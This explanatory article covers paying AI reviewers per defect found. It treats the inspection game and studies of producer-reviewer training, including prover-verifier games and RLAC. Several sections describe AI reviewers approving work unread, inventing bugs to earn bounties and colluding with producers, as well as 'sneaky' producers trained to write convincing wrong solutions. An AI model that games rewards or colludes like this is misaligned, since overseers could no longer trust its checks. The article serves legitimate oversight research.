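# Paying AI reviewers per defect found, and how such bounties get gamed

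## How a bounty for defects replaces a shared reward

In a team where one AI system makes something and another checks it, a defect bounty pays the checker a set amount for each fault it finds. Similar ideas appeared earlier in software security and in the economics of law enforcement. In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying enforcers enough that collusion would not be worth their while, as *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

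AI systems already check each other's work on a large scale. OpenAI's Codex uses one model both to write code and to review it. By October 2025, Codex was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

The producer is the agent that makes the work, and the reviewer is the agent that checks it. The payer, such as a developer training models or a company running a bounty programme, sets the rules and funds the rewards. The judge, which may be a person, a program or a third model, decides whether a reported defect is real.

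### Why a shared reward favours approval

In a simple example, a producer writes code and a reviewer reads it. The payer gives each of them 5 units whenever the reviewer approves the code. Careful reading costs the reviewer 1 unit. Three in ten pieces of code contain a defect, and careful reading always finds it.

A reviewer that approves every piece without reading it earns 5 units per piece. A reviewer that reads everything and rejects the defective pieces earns 5 units on only seven pieces in ten and loses 1 unit on every piece for the reading, so it averages 2.5. Reading the code and approving it anyway earns 4. The reviewer therefore does best by approving work unread and worst by reporting defects honestly. The producer has no reason to object, since it also earns 5 units for every approved piece.

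The payer could instead tie the shared reward to a later test of the finished work. Suppose the producer repairs whatever the reviewer finds, at no further cost to the reviewer. Careful reading now earns the reviewer 5 − 1 = 4 units, but if the later test catches half of the defective pieces, approving work unread still earns 4.25. Reading earns more only when the test catches more than two thirds of them, and a payer with a test that good has less need of a reviewer.

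*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two agents that check each other's work and share a reward for correct verdicts. Without evidence, an agent earns more reward by accepting the other's work than by rejecting it whenever the other is right more than half the time. In the paper's experiments, pairs of agents running an ordinary model did drift into accepting each other's work unchecked.

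A shared reward also makes it hard to tell which agent earned it. Chenchen Zhang's survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding among the main risks of team rewards, because an agent that contributes almost nothing receives the same credit as the rest. Longer exchanges between agents make it harder for training to isolate the effect of a single decision, such as a remark about one faulty line.

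*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in a pair of agents, where one plans and monitors while the other works through the problem. Both learned from a single reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often just copied or summarised what the first had written, and the pair's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4. The shared reward was not the only cause. The researchers traced part of the effect to a term in the training formula that divides by the number of turns and so favours short exchanges. Removing it helped but did not eliminate the problem. The agent that went idle was the worker, not the monitor, so the case is stronger evidence about shared rewards in general than about reviewing.

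### What "reward" means for a model

The reward for a model in training is a number, not money, and the training procedure uses it to adjust the model. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the procedure makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model in training writes four reviews of the same defective code under the shared reward above. Three approve it unread and score 5 each. The fourth reads the code and rejects it, which scores −1. The average is 3.5, so the update makes approval more likely and rejection less likely. After thousands of such updates the model approves nearly everything, without ever needing to want the units or plan how to get them. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" to mean that the training signal raises the probability of a behaviour, whether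 or not the model reasons about rewards.

The review cost needs the same translation, since a model does not get bored. It exists in training only if the scoring penalises careful reading, for instance by deducting points for each check or for long answers. A developer may also introduce one by accident. In the experiment with the idle agent, the term that favoured short exchanges worked much like a review cost.

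Some users offer rewards in the instructions they give to an already trained model. *Bug hunt*, a published set of instructions for the coding agent Claude Code, offers the bug-finding agent 1, 5 or 10 points for a bug of low, medium or critical severity. These points don't update the model and affect its behaviour only as text in its instructions. How strongly they affect it is a separate question from how training rewards work. Any real money goes to the people who run the model.

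### Do teams of AI agents check less?

The arithmetic above shows what a reviewer would do if it followed its reward. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured whether actual teams neglect checking. It compared a single coding agent with a team of one manager and eight coders on the same job, with all the agents running on the same model. In the main task, the agents built a program that reads the records of intensive-care patients and decides whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the data supplied, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings in every run. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

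The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6, but only about 5 on Opus 4.1 and 1 on Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and check whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had seen it miss patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than the single agent, even though a team of nine had nine agents who could have run the program. Across all five models, the single agent led by 24 points on average, but by only about 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The researchers call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that bystanders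 in a group tend to leave an emergency to someone else.

That explanation is strong for the sepsis task and weaker elsewhere. Nobody assigned the agents to test or not to test, so the analysis cannot prove that the missing checks caused the gap. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, teams trailed by 3 to 17 points, and the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from an overlapping group, found across 12 tasks that teams did better on business goals and worse on safety and ethics.

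The most relevant result here is that adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. In each layout, a coder could not finish a subtask until its reviewer approved. They tested each layout with and without instructions to look at the safety of the whole system. Giving one coder responsibility for the entire system's safety, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start worked best.

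None of these agents earned anything for finding a defect, so the experiment shows the problem but does not test a bounty. It does suggest that appointing a reviewer is not enough, and that making one agent answerable for the result could be a cheaper alternative to payment.

A reviewer that shares a model with the producer can still report problems in the producer's work. The Codex reviewer, which OpenAI trained specifically for code review, commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written code.

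### The parts of a bounty scheme

A bounty changes what the reviewer earns by approving. The payer drops the shared reward and pays for defects instead, in a fixed sequence.

The reviewer files a report pointing to a particular defect, and the judge accepts or rejects it. In the coding experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, the report is a one-line test that should fail if the code has the bug, and the judge is a program that runs the test. If the judge accepts the report, the reviewer receives the bounty, b, and the producer loses the producer's charge, L. If the judge rejects it, the reviewer loses the report charge, f. The reviewer bears the review cost, c, either way. The payer covers any part of the bounty that the producer's charge does not.

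The report charge exists because wrong reports also do harm. Trębacz and colleagues value a finding as the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of human verification, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. The bounty and the report charge tie the reviewer's reward to part of that calculation.

The running example from here on uses b = 10, c = 1, f = 2 and L = 4. The table shows what each party gains or loses, excluding what the payer spends on the judge.

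| What happens | Reviewer | Producer | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer does not check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer checks and reports nothing | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge accepts a report | 10 − 1 = 9 | −4 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| Judge rejects a report | −1 − 2 = −3 | 0 | 2 |

If three in ten pieces are defective and the judge makes no mistakes, a reviewer that reads everything now averages 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 units per piece, while one that approves without reading gets 0. The ranking of the four earlier training reviews also reverses. The three approvals score 0 and the review that read the code and reported the defect scores 9, so the update makes reporting more likely.

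### Who pays

In the running example, the producer covers 4 units of the 10-unit bounty and the payer adds 6. The payer could make the rule zero-sum, so that the reviewer gains exactly what the producer loses, by raising the producer's charge to 10 or cutting the bounty to 4. Several experiments have trained models under such opposed rewards. At the other extreme, the producer pays nothing and the payer funds the whole bounty.

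In training, a developer can credit one model with 10 units and debit another by 4 without taking the other 6 from anywhere. Where the units come from still affects behaviour, because it determines what the two agents gain as a pair. Under a zero-sum rule, an accepted report only moves units from one agent to the other. In the running example, the pair gains 6 units from each accepted report, or 5 after the review cost, so a producer and reviewer that can coordinate have a reason to generate more accepted reports.

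The best-known scheme with an outside payer is the software bug bounty, a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. The company typically pays more for severe flaws, and only the first valid report of a flaw earns anything, as in the model that *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) adopts. OpenAI and Google run such programmes, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) cites their announcements. Some programmes elsewhere closed in 2026 as large numbers of AI-written reports arrived. The programmer who wrote the flaw normally pays no charge, so L is zero.

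### How the payment invites gaming

Each part of the scheme gives someone an opening.

A reviewer can report defects that do not exist or do not matter, hoping that the judge accepts some of them. A user's instruction file for coding agents, *adversarial review*, warns that an agent told to find bugs will find them "even if it has to invent them". A producer can plant an easy defect to distract the reviewer from a worse one, or to help a reviewer it cooperates with earn the bounty. The two can share the proceeds when the bounty exceeds the producer's charge for the defect. They can also agree that the reviewer will ignore a real defect in return for a favour from the producer. When several reviewers look at the same work, they can report the same defect many times, or each leave the reading to the others.

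## What the payment does to care and to checking

A bounty changes how carefully the producer works and how often the reviewer checks, even when every report is honest and nobody colludes. In the running example, the reviewer earned 2 units per piece by reading everything, because three pieces in ten were defective. But a producer that loses 4 units for each accepted defect has a reason to make fewer, and the reviewer earns less from checking as defects become rarer.

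Economists analyse this problem with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and another decides whether to spend resources checking. Agarwal and colleagues base their training method on this game and cite versions of it about crime, arms control, income tax and pollution.

### The inspection game

The producer chooses between careful work, which contains no defect, and careless work, which always contains one. Carelessness saves effort worth G = 2 units. At the same time, without knowing the producer's choice, the reviewer either lets the work through or checks it. In this simple version, every check ends in a report. The judge always accepts a report on careless work and rejects a report on careful work. With b = 10, c = 1, f = 2 and L = 4, the payoffs are as follows.

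| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Producer is careless | Producer 2 − 4 = −2; reviewer 10 − 1 = 9 | Producer 2; reviewer 0 |
| Producer is careful | Producer 0; reviewer −2 − 1 = −3 | Producer 0; reviewer 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the producer is careless, the reviewer does best to check, and if the reviewer checks, the producer does best to be careful. But checking careful work only loses the reviewer units, so the reviewer stops, and the producer then does best to be careless again. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side varies its behaviour in proportions that leave the other nothing to gain by switching.

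Those proportions follow from each side's indifference. Let q be the share of work that is defective. A check earns the reviewer b if there is a defect, loses it f if there is none, and costs c either way. Checking and not checking are therefore worth the same when

qb − (1 − q)f − c = 0, which gives q = (f + c)/(b + f).

Let p be the share of work that the reviewer checks. Carelessness gains the producer G every time and loses it L whenever the reviewer checks, so the producer is indifferent when

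G − pL = 0, which gives p = G/L.

In the example, 25% (3/12) of the work is defective, and the reviewer checks 50% (2/4) of all the work. The formulas hold only if the bounty exceeds the review cost and the producer's charge exceeds the gain from carelessness. If that charge, L, were below 2, the producer would be careless even if the reviewer checked everything.

The reviewer's bounty, charge and cost determine how much work is defective, while the producer's gain and charge determine how much the reviewer checks. The reviewer breaks even on a check and report when the chance of a defect is (f + c)/(b + f), so the producer can let the chance of a defect rise to that level before checking becomes worthwhile.

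| Setting | Defective work | Work the reviewer checks | Defective work that slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 10, f = 2, L = 4 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Report charge raised to f = 10 | 55% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Bounty raised to b = 20 | 14% | 50% | 7% |
| Producer's charge raised to L = 8 | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Zero-sum rule with b = L = 10 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Zero-sum rule with b = L = 4 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

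Doubling the producer's charge from 4 to 8 halves checking but does not change the defect rate, so more defects reach the payer. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in 1989 and 1990, and Agarwal and colleagues call it the paradox of penalties. Moving to a zero-sum rule has the same drawback if the payer raises L to 10, and a worse one if the payer cuts the bounty to 4.

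Raising the report charge f from 2 to 10 more than doubles the defect rate, because a reviewer that stands to lose 10 units on a wrong report needs a higher chance of finding a defect before checking is worthwhile. This effect comes from the assumption that every check ends in a report. A reviewer that reports every defect and no sound work never pays the charge, so its break-even probability is c/b, or 10%, whatever f is. Most reviewers fall in between. If a reviewer wrongly reports one sound piece in five, the break-even probability is about 13% at f = 2 and 25% at f = 10.

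A low report charge is not always better, though. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) models rewards for successful police work together with penalties for wrongful arrest. In that model, stronger penalties can reduce wrongful arrests but increase crime. When penalties start very low, however, raising them reduces both, because weak penalties lead to poor investigations, which deter little crime. The simple formula leaves this effect out because its judge never punishes a careful producer.

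### Why checking stops paying

Suppose training or tighter rules bring the defect rate down to 5%. A check in the running example then earns 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 2 − 1 = −2.4 units on average, compared with 1.8 units at a defect rate of 40%. The reviewer does better by approving everything, so it stops checking, even though its past checks may be why defects are so rare.

A bounty therefore cannot keep defects near zero for long, because good checking leaves fewer defects to pay for. Economists have proved versions of this for human enforcement. *How to Deter Crimes?* (Bac and Bag, 2019) shows that when crimes are independent of one another, tying enforcers' pay to detections cannot raise compliance beyond a certain level. Tying pay to a verifiable measure of crime itself removes this limit.

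Different amounts of checking can also produce the same number of detected defects. Suppose that with light checking half of all work is defective, and the reviewer checks 20 pieces in every hundred and finds 10 defects. With full checking, only one piece in ten is defective, so the reviewer checks all hundred and also finds 10. The bounties are the same, but light checking takes a fifth of the effort. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only how many offenders its agent detects. When several levels of monitoring produce the same count, the authority can induce only the lowest. Heavier punishment can even weaken deterrence in this model, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can induce.

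A payer could avoid the problem by rewarding the reviewer for a low defect rate in the finished work. The payer would then need to count defects without relying on the reviewer's own reports, for example by checking a random sample of the work the reviewer let through.

### When the reviewer commits first

So far neither side has seen the other's choice in advance. Now suppose the reviewer commits to a checking rate and the producer learns it before deciding how to work. Luciano Andreozzi analysed this case in 2004 and found that giving inspectors stronger incentives to enforce the law increased the number of offences. Agarwal and colleagues cite this result as an example of how rewarding inspectors can backfire.

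An extension of the running example, simpler than a full model of law enforcement, shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the reviewer also loses 7 units for every defective piece, caught or not, because the payer holds it partly responsible for quality. If the reviewer commits to checking slightly more than half the work, the producer is always careful. The reviewer then loses 3 units on each check and averages about −1.5 per piece. If the reviewer commits to checking slightly less than half, the producer is always careless. The reviewer then earns 9 units on about half the pieces but loses 7 on all of them, for an average of about −2.5. The reviewer therefore prefers the higher rate, which results in no defects.

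Now the payer raises the bounty from 10 to 14. The higher checking rate still gives the reviewer an average of −1.5, but the lower one now gives 0.5 × 13 − 7 = −0.5. The reviewer switches to the lower rate, and all the work becomes defective. A reviewer with no stake in quality would have chosen the lower rate even at a bounty of 10.

The reversal depends on the reviewer moving first. A reviewer that knows the producer will respond can reduce its checking just enough to keep the producer making defects. When both sides move at once, the reviewer takes the defect rate as given and cannot raise it by checking less. A reviewer that plans over many rounds can gain the same advantage as one that moves first, without any formal commitment.

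A reviewer in training is less likely to learn this, at least when each update depends only on the reviews in the current batch. Such an update does not reward the reviewer for defects that the producer makes later. The risk is greater for an agent that plans ahead and reviews the same producer's work repeatedly.

The payer benefits when it is the one that can commit to a checking rate. If it fixes the rate just above G/L and can make sure the checks happen, a producer that knows the rate will work carefully. The payer must then pay for many checks that find nothing.

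### Laboratory tests with people

The formulas assume that both sides respond exactly to each other. Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested this in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, with 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz, then played all 30 rounds in a randomly assigned role, as either a potential thief or an inspector.

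In each round, two potential thieves could steal from each other, and each had one inspector. A thief gained 5 points by stealing, and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to inspect and earned 10 if the inspection exposed a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other, and the researchers reversed the order for about half of the participants.

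Inspectors paid nothing extra for inspecting an honest person, so the predicted theft rate is c/b, or 50%, under both punishments. The predicted inspection rate is G/L, which falls from 83% under the lighter punishment to 20% under the heavier one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Predicted | Observed, light punishment first | Observed, heavy punishment first |
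|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, heavy punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, light punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Heavier punishment reduced inspection, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, contrary to the theory. In *Crime and Punishment*, an earlier presentation of the experiment, Rauhut (2006) estimated that theft fell by an average of 21 percentage points and inspection by 15. At the exchange rates given there, a fruitless inspection cost an inspector 10 cents, while the heavier punishment cost a thief €2.50. Such small stakes may be one reason the inspectors responded so weakly.

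Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, fitted a learning model to the results and found that people learned only slowly in this game. Rauhut and Junker also simulated players that knew nothing about their opponents' payoffs and responded only to how often they had met theft or inspection. Without random errors, these players' rates of theft and inspection matched the theoretical rates on average but swung widely around them. As errors increased, punishment began to deter theft. Players whose decisions were about half random matched the human results most closely.

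The error-free simulation is the closer comparison for models in training, because its players also adjust to past results. It suggests that the paradox of penalties does not require sophisticated players, and that a trained pair may swing between careless and careful phases instead of settling at the equilibrium.

In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) changed the inspectors' reward instead of the punishment, which is closer to raising a bounty. With 200 participants, larger rewards reduced theft, as the formula predicts. They also increased inspection, although the formula predicts no change. The formula's error favours the payer, since larger rewards brought both more care and more checking.

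Who receives the producer's charge also matters. According to *Encouraging compliance* (2014), standard theory predicts that fines for breaking a rule deter offences, while bonuses for keeping it encourage offences. This makes sense if the inspecting authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses. A larger fine is then also a larger bounty for the authority, and a larger bonus acts like a report charge because it makes inspecting honest people more expensive. In the article's experiment, fines were effective.

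### Two language models under fixed and changing rewards

Agarwal and colleagues trained a producer and a reviewer in a version of the inspection game. Their equations give the same equilibrium as above. In their version, the producer's gain from carelessness represents whatever ordinary training has taught it to gain from a persuasive wrong answer. They argue that learning agents need not settle at this equilibrium, and that the payer may not want them to. The payer would prefer careful work with little checking, since checks cost money, but fixed rewards cannot sustain that combination. Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards during training.

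Both agents began as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for writing code. The producer received a programming problem and either wrote a solution or declined. The reviewer saw the problem and the solution, and either submitted its one-line test or stayed silent. The researchers scored each result by its value to the payer.

| Outcome | Value to the payer |
|---|---|
| Correct solution, no false alarm | 1.0 |
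| Wrong solution, caught by the reviewer | 0.5 |
| Producer declines | 0.1 |
| Correct solution, flagged as wrong | −0.3 |
| Wrong solution, missed by the reviewer | −1.0 |

These values are separate from the rewards that trained the agents. A controller chose the rewards from eight preset profiles. Some rewarded the producer more for declining or penalised it more for caught errors, and others rewarded the reviewer more for a catch or penalised it more for a false alarm. In each of 80 rounds, the producer trained first while the reviewer stayed fixed, and then the reviewer trained against the fixed producer. The controller then measured the payer's value on separate problems and used the result to choose the next profile, favouring those that had done well while still trying the others.

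The share of all responses that were wrong solutions fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on 200 held-out problems. The researchers compared this with three runs under fixed rewards:

- A pair trained on the default profile throughout ended at 59.8%.
- A pair trained on simple rewards of 0 or 1 ended at 60.8%.
- A producer trained alone for the same total number of updates ended at 62.2%.

In the default-profile run, the reviewer stopped checking almost entirely. When the researchers tested it midway through training, it stayed silent on 99.7% of solutions. They attribute this to the inspection-game mechanism, in which correct solutions become so common that the reviewer has too little to gain from checking.

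The rarity of bugs cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly six in ten responses on the held-out problems were still wrong at the end of that run. The default rewards also made it safe for the reviewer to stay silent. It earned 1 point for a catch, but could lose 1 for a false alarm, and lost 0.15 for a test that missed a bug and 2 for a malformed test. If it stayed silent, it earned 0.05 on correct code and lost nothing on wrong code. A small model that often writes poor tests could therefore score best by staying silent well before bugs became rare. Once the reviewer went silent, the producer earned 0.1 for a wrong solution, the same as for declining, so the rewards gave it no incentive to stop guessing.

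The run with rewards of 0 or 1 failed differently. Its reviewer kept checking because it was not penalized for bad tests. But the producer received 0 for a wrong solution whether or not the reviewer caught it, so L in the inspection game was zero and checking could not deter anything.

Most of the improvement under changing rewards came from the producer. The researchers paired producers and reviewers from different stages of that run and averaged the payer's value for each pair. The untrained pair averaged −0.053. Replacing only the producer with its fully trained version raised the average to 0.176, while replacing only the reviewer raised it to 0.085. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewards can make a producer more cautious than that they can make a reviewer more useful.

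Part of that caution was declining more problems. A low rate of wrong answers means little on its own, because a producer can reach it by answering almost nothing. When the researchers trained a producer alone and gave it 0.1 points for declining, it declined 97.5% of problems and got 1% wrong. The producer trained under changing rewards was more selective about which problems it declined. When the researchers forced it to answer the held-out problems it had declined, it got 86% wrong, compared with 58% when it had to answer all of them.

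The improvement carried over only partly to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. On 400 of these, the producer trained under changing rewards gave wrong solutions to 56.75%, compared with 84% for the producer trained on 0-or-1 rewards. However, it declined so often that it also solved fewer problems. The pair was also worth less to the payer than the original untrained pair. The researchers explain that the balance between answering and declining, learned on one set of problems, did not suit a harder one. The scoring may have contributed. A caught error is worth 0.5 and a declined problem only 0.1, so declining loses value whenever the reviewer would have caught the mistake.

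The researchers trained each variant only once. Their confidence intervals cover variation between problems but not between training runs, so the size of the gap could change on a repeat. The controller's final estimates for the eight profiles were nearly equal, ranging from 0.260 to 0.278, and the default profile ranked third. If changing the rewards did cause the improvement, the benefit seems to have come from the changes themselves rather than from finding one better set of payments.

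## Training producer and reviewer with opposed rewards

Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards during training to keep both agents improving. Other researchers use fixed, opposed rewards. The producer earns reward when its work passes review, and the reviewer earns reward when it judges the work correctly or finds a fault. Both models keep learning, so a trick that works against one version of the opponent may fail against the next. Schemes from 2021 and 2024 reward the reviewer for correct verdicts, while two from late 2025 and early 2026 come closer to rewarding it per defect.

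### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game around yes-or-no questions. The producer (the "prover") sends a message arguing for "yes", even when the correct answer is no. The reviewer (the "verifier") reads the message and estimates the probability that the answer is yes.

Training teaches the reviewer and the producer to reduce separate penalties. The reviewer's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and the producer's is −log of the probability the reviewer gave to "yes". If the correct answer is "no" and the reviewer gives "yes" a 90% probability, the reviewer's penalty is about 2.3 and the producer's is about 0.1. The two penalties therefore conflict only when the correct answer is "no".

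In one task, the reviewer had to decide whether a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. The producer saw the whole grid, but the reviewer could examine only part of it and relied on the producer's message to know where to look. After training, the producer sent the location of the blue plus if there was one, and otherwise the location of the most convincing lookalike. The reviewer looked there and rejected the lookalikes.

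For comparison, the researchers trained another reviewer alongside a cooperative producer that always argued for the correct answer. They then froze both reviewers and trained producers to fool them. Both reviewers still accepted every true claim. The one from the opposed game also rejected the false claims, while the one from the cooperative game accepted them all. Its producer had never sent it a false claim, so its training had not rewarded checking. It therefore scored zero on specificity, the share of false claims that a reviewer rejects. The paper's tables label this measure precision, but the captions call it specificity, and only that reading fits, since a reviewer that accepts true claims cannot have zero precision.

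The order of moves matters, as it does in the inspection game. The researchers compared eight orderings of three events: the producer's commitment to a strategy, the reviewer's commitment to a strategy, and the arrival of the question. If the producer commits first, the reviewer can exploit any information in its messages, so the producer's best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing. If the reviewer commits first, before seeing the question, every equilibrium is a reliable checking procedure. If both commit at the same time, a reliable procedure is an equilibrium, but so is a reviewer that ignores all messages.

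In the inspection game, a reviewer that moved first could do harm because its reward came from defects. A reviewer rewarded for correct verdicts gains nothing from defects, because it gets the maximum reward when all the work is sound and it approves everything. Moving first therefore leads it to choose the rule that is hardest to fool.

### Helpful and sneaky producers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI to get solutions that people could check. When they trained a model only to get grade-school maths problems right, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct.

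In their version, a large model writes worked solutions and a smaller one scores how likely each is to be correct. An instruction tells the large model which of two roles to play. In the helpful role it earns more for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are incorrect and convincing. Each round has two phases:

1. The reviewer trains on solutions from the original producer and from the producers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. It learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
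2. The reviewer stays fixed while the producer trains in both roles. A solution that scores below the average for its group earns −1. A solution above the average earns the difference if its correctness suits the role, and loses the difference if it does not.

Both models return to their original weights before the next round. Only the reviewer's collection of examples changes, so each new reviewer learns from the tricks that fooled earlier reviewers.

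Over successive rounds, the sneaky producer needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the reviewer. The researchers also tried a reward that put the producer's role first, with a flat penalty for any solution whose correctness did not match that role. This worked less well, and they suspect the reason is that solutions from the two roles quickly developed recognisable styles, which let the reviewer tell them apart without learning to spot errors.

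Training went well when the reviewer had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the producer's computing budget. It became unstable when the reviewer had only a ten-thousandth, and a reviewer as large as the producer did not become harder to fool. The researchers suggest that a sneaky producer can more easily predict the mistakes of a reviewer similar to itself, though they could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. If they are right, using one model for both jobs, as many agent teams do, makes the reviewer easier to fool.

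The researchers also asked human contractors to judge solutions under a time limit. In later rounds, the contractors judged the helpful producer's solutions faster and more accurately. They judged the sneaky producer's solutions less accurately, but that result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed.

The helpful producer's work was easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful producer at about 60% and the other model at about 80%. To reduce this loss, they split the producer's job between two models. The solver trains only to get the answer right. The translator rewrites the solution in a form that the reviewer can check, and earns its reward only if it keeps the solver's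 answer. A sneaky translator, which receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it, argues for a wrong one.

On 1,024 test problems, 57.0% of the solver's answers and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the older method. The first two scores are nearly equal because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The translations may also be easier to check. Kim and Lee saw shorter and more structured solutions, and the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the reviewer in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people.

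### Paying for verdicts and paying for defects

The reviewers in these games get the same reward for approving sound work as for rejecting faulty work, whereas a bounty rewards only finding faults.

Suppose the payer gives the reviewer 10 units for every correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. A check costs the reviewer 1 unit and always reveals the truth. If a share q of the work is defective, approving everything unread earns an average of 10(1 − q) per item, while checking earns 10 − 1 = 9. Checking therefore earns more only when q is above 10%. A reviewer that earns a 10-unit bounty per defect and never makes a wrong report has the same threshold, c/b, the cost of a check divided by the bounty. Paying for correct verdicts therefore does not keep a reviewer checking once defects become rare.

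Prover-verifier training avoids this by having the sneaky producer write wrong solutions on purpose, so half of the reviewer's examples are wrong no matter how good the helpful producer becomes. *SPC* (2025) similarly trains one copy of a model to write reasoning errors that are hard to detect and another copy to find them.

The two payments differ more when a check leaves the reviewer unsure. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the work is defective. Under payment for verdicts, rejecting earns 10p and approving earns 10(1 − p), so the reviewer rejects only when p is above 1/2. Under the bounty with a report charge of 2, reporting earns 10p − 2(1 − p), which is better than staying silent whenever p is above 1/6. Without the charge, the reviewer gains by reporting whenever p is above zero. The same evidence therefore leads to more reports under a bounty, both of real defects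 and false alarms.

### RLAC: one suspected error at a time

RLAC, short for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, rewards the reviewer only when it finds a fault. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*RLAC*, 2025) designed it for long texts and programs that would take a lot of work to check completely.

A biography is fully correct only if every claim in it is correct. If each claim scores 1 when true and 0 when false, the biography's score is the lowest claim score. The reviewer's job is to point the judge to the weakest claim, so that the judge can find this score with a single check. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if text a, written for task s, passes the check c that the reviewer chose, and 0 if it fails. The producer trains to maximise the average of R, and the reviewer trains to minimise it.

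For biographies, one round of training works as follows:

1. The producer writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The reviewer reads each biography and names a sentence and a false claim in it. It makes four such attempts per biography.
3. The judge, an automated fact-checker, confirms that the sentence contains the claim and compares the claim with Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the reviewer gets 1 and the producer 0. If the claim is true, the producer gets 1 and the reviewer 0.
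5. Training makes the producer's successful biographies more likely than its failed ones, and the reviewer's accepted reports more likely than its rejected ones.

The bounty and the producer's charge are therefore both 1, and the report charge is zero. The two rewards always add up to 1, so each side gains only what the other loses, as under a zero-sum rule. The reviewer must also make an accusation every time, even when the biography is flawless. This prevents it from staying silent, as the reviewer of Agarwal and colleagues came to do under the default rewards.

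The researchers tested the method on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model supplied both the producer and the reviewer. They trained on 120 people and tested on another 50. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies. FactScore is the share of a text's individual facts that are correct, and judge calls are the fact-checks used in training.

| Training method | FactScore, 4B | Judge calls, 4B | FactScore, 8B | Judge calls, 8B |
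|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.619 | – | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed scoring model, no fact-checks (ArmoRM) | 0.677 | – | 0.723 | – |
| Fact-check of every claim (FactTune-FS) | 0.775 | 341,657 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.817 | 48,000 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The clearest result is the reduction in fact-checks. On the larger model, RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer than a method that checked every claim for eight-sentence biographies, and 4.4 times fewer for four-sentence ones. The difference in quality was smaller. RLAC's eight-sentence biographies averaged 24.3 correct facts and 3.0 wrong ones, compared with 25.1 and 3.8 for the method that checked every claim.

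Two further runs on the smaller model tested which parts of the scheme matter. In one, the judge gave random verdicts, and FactScore ended at 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's score. The reviewer's accusations therefore did not help without a reliable judge.

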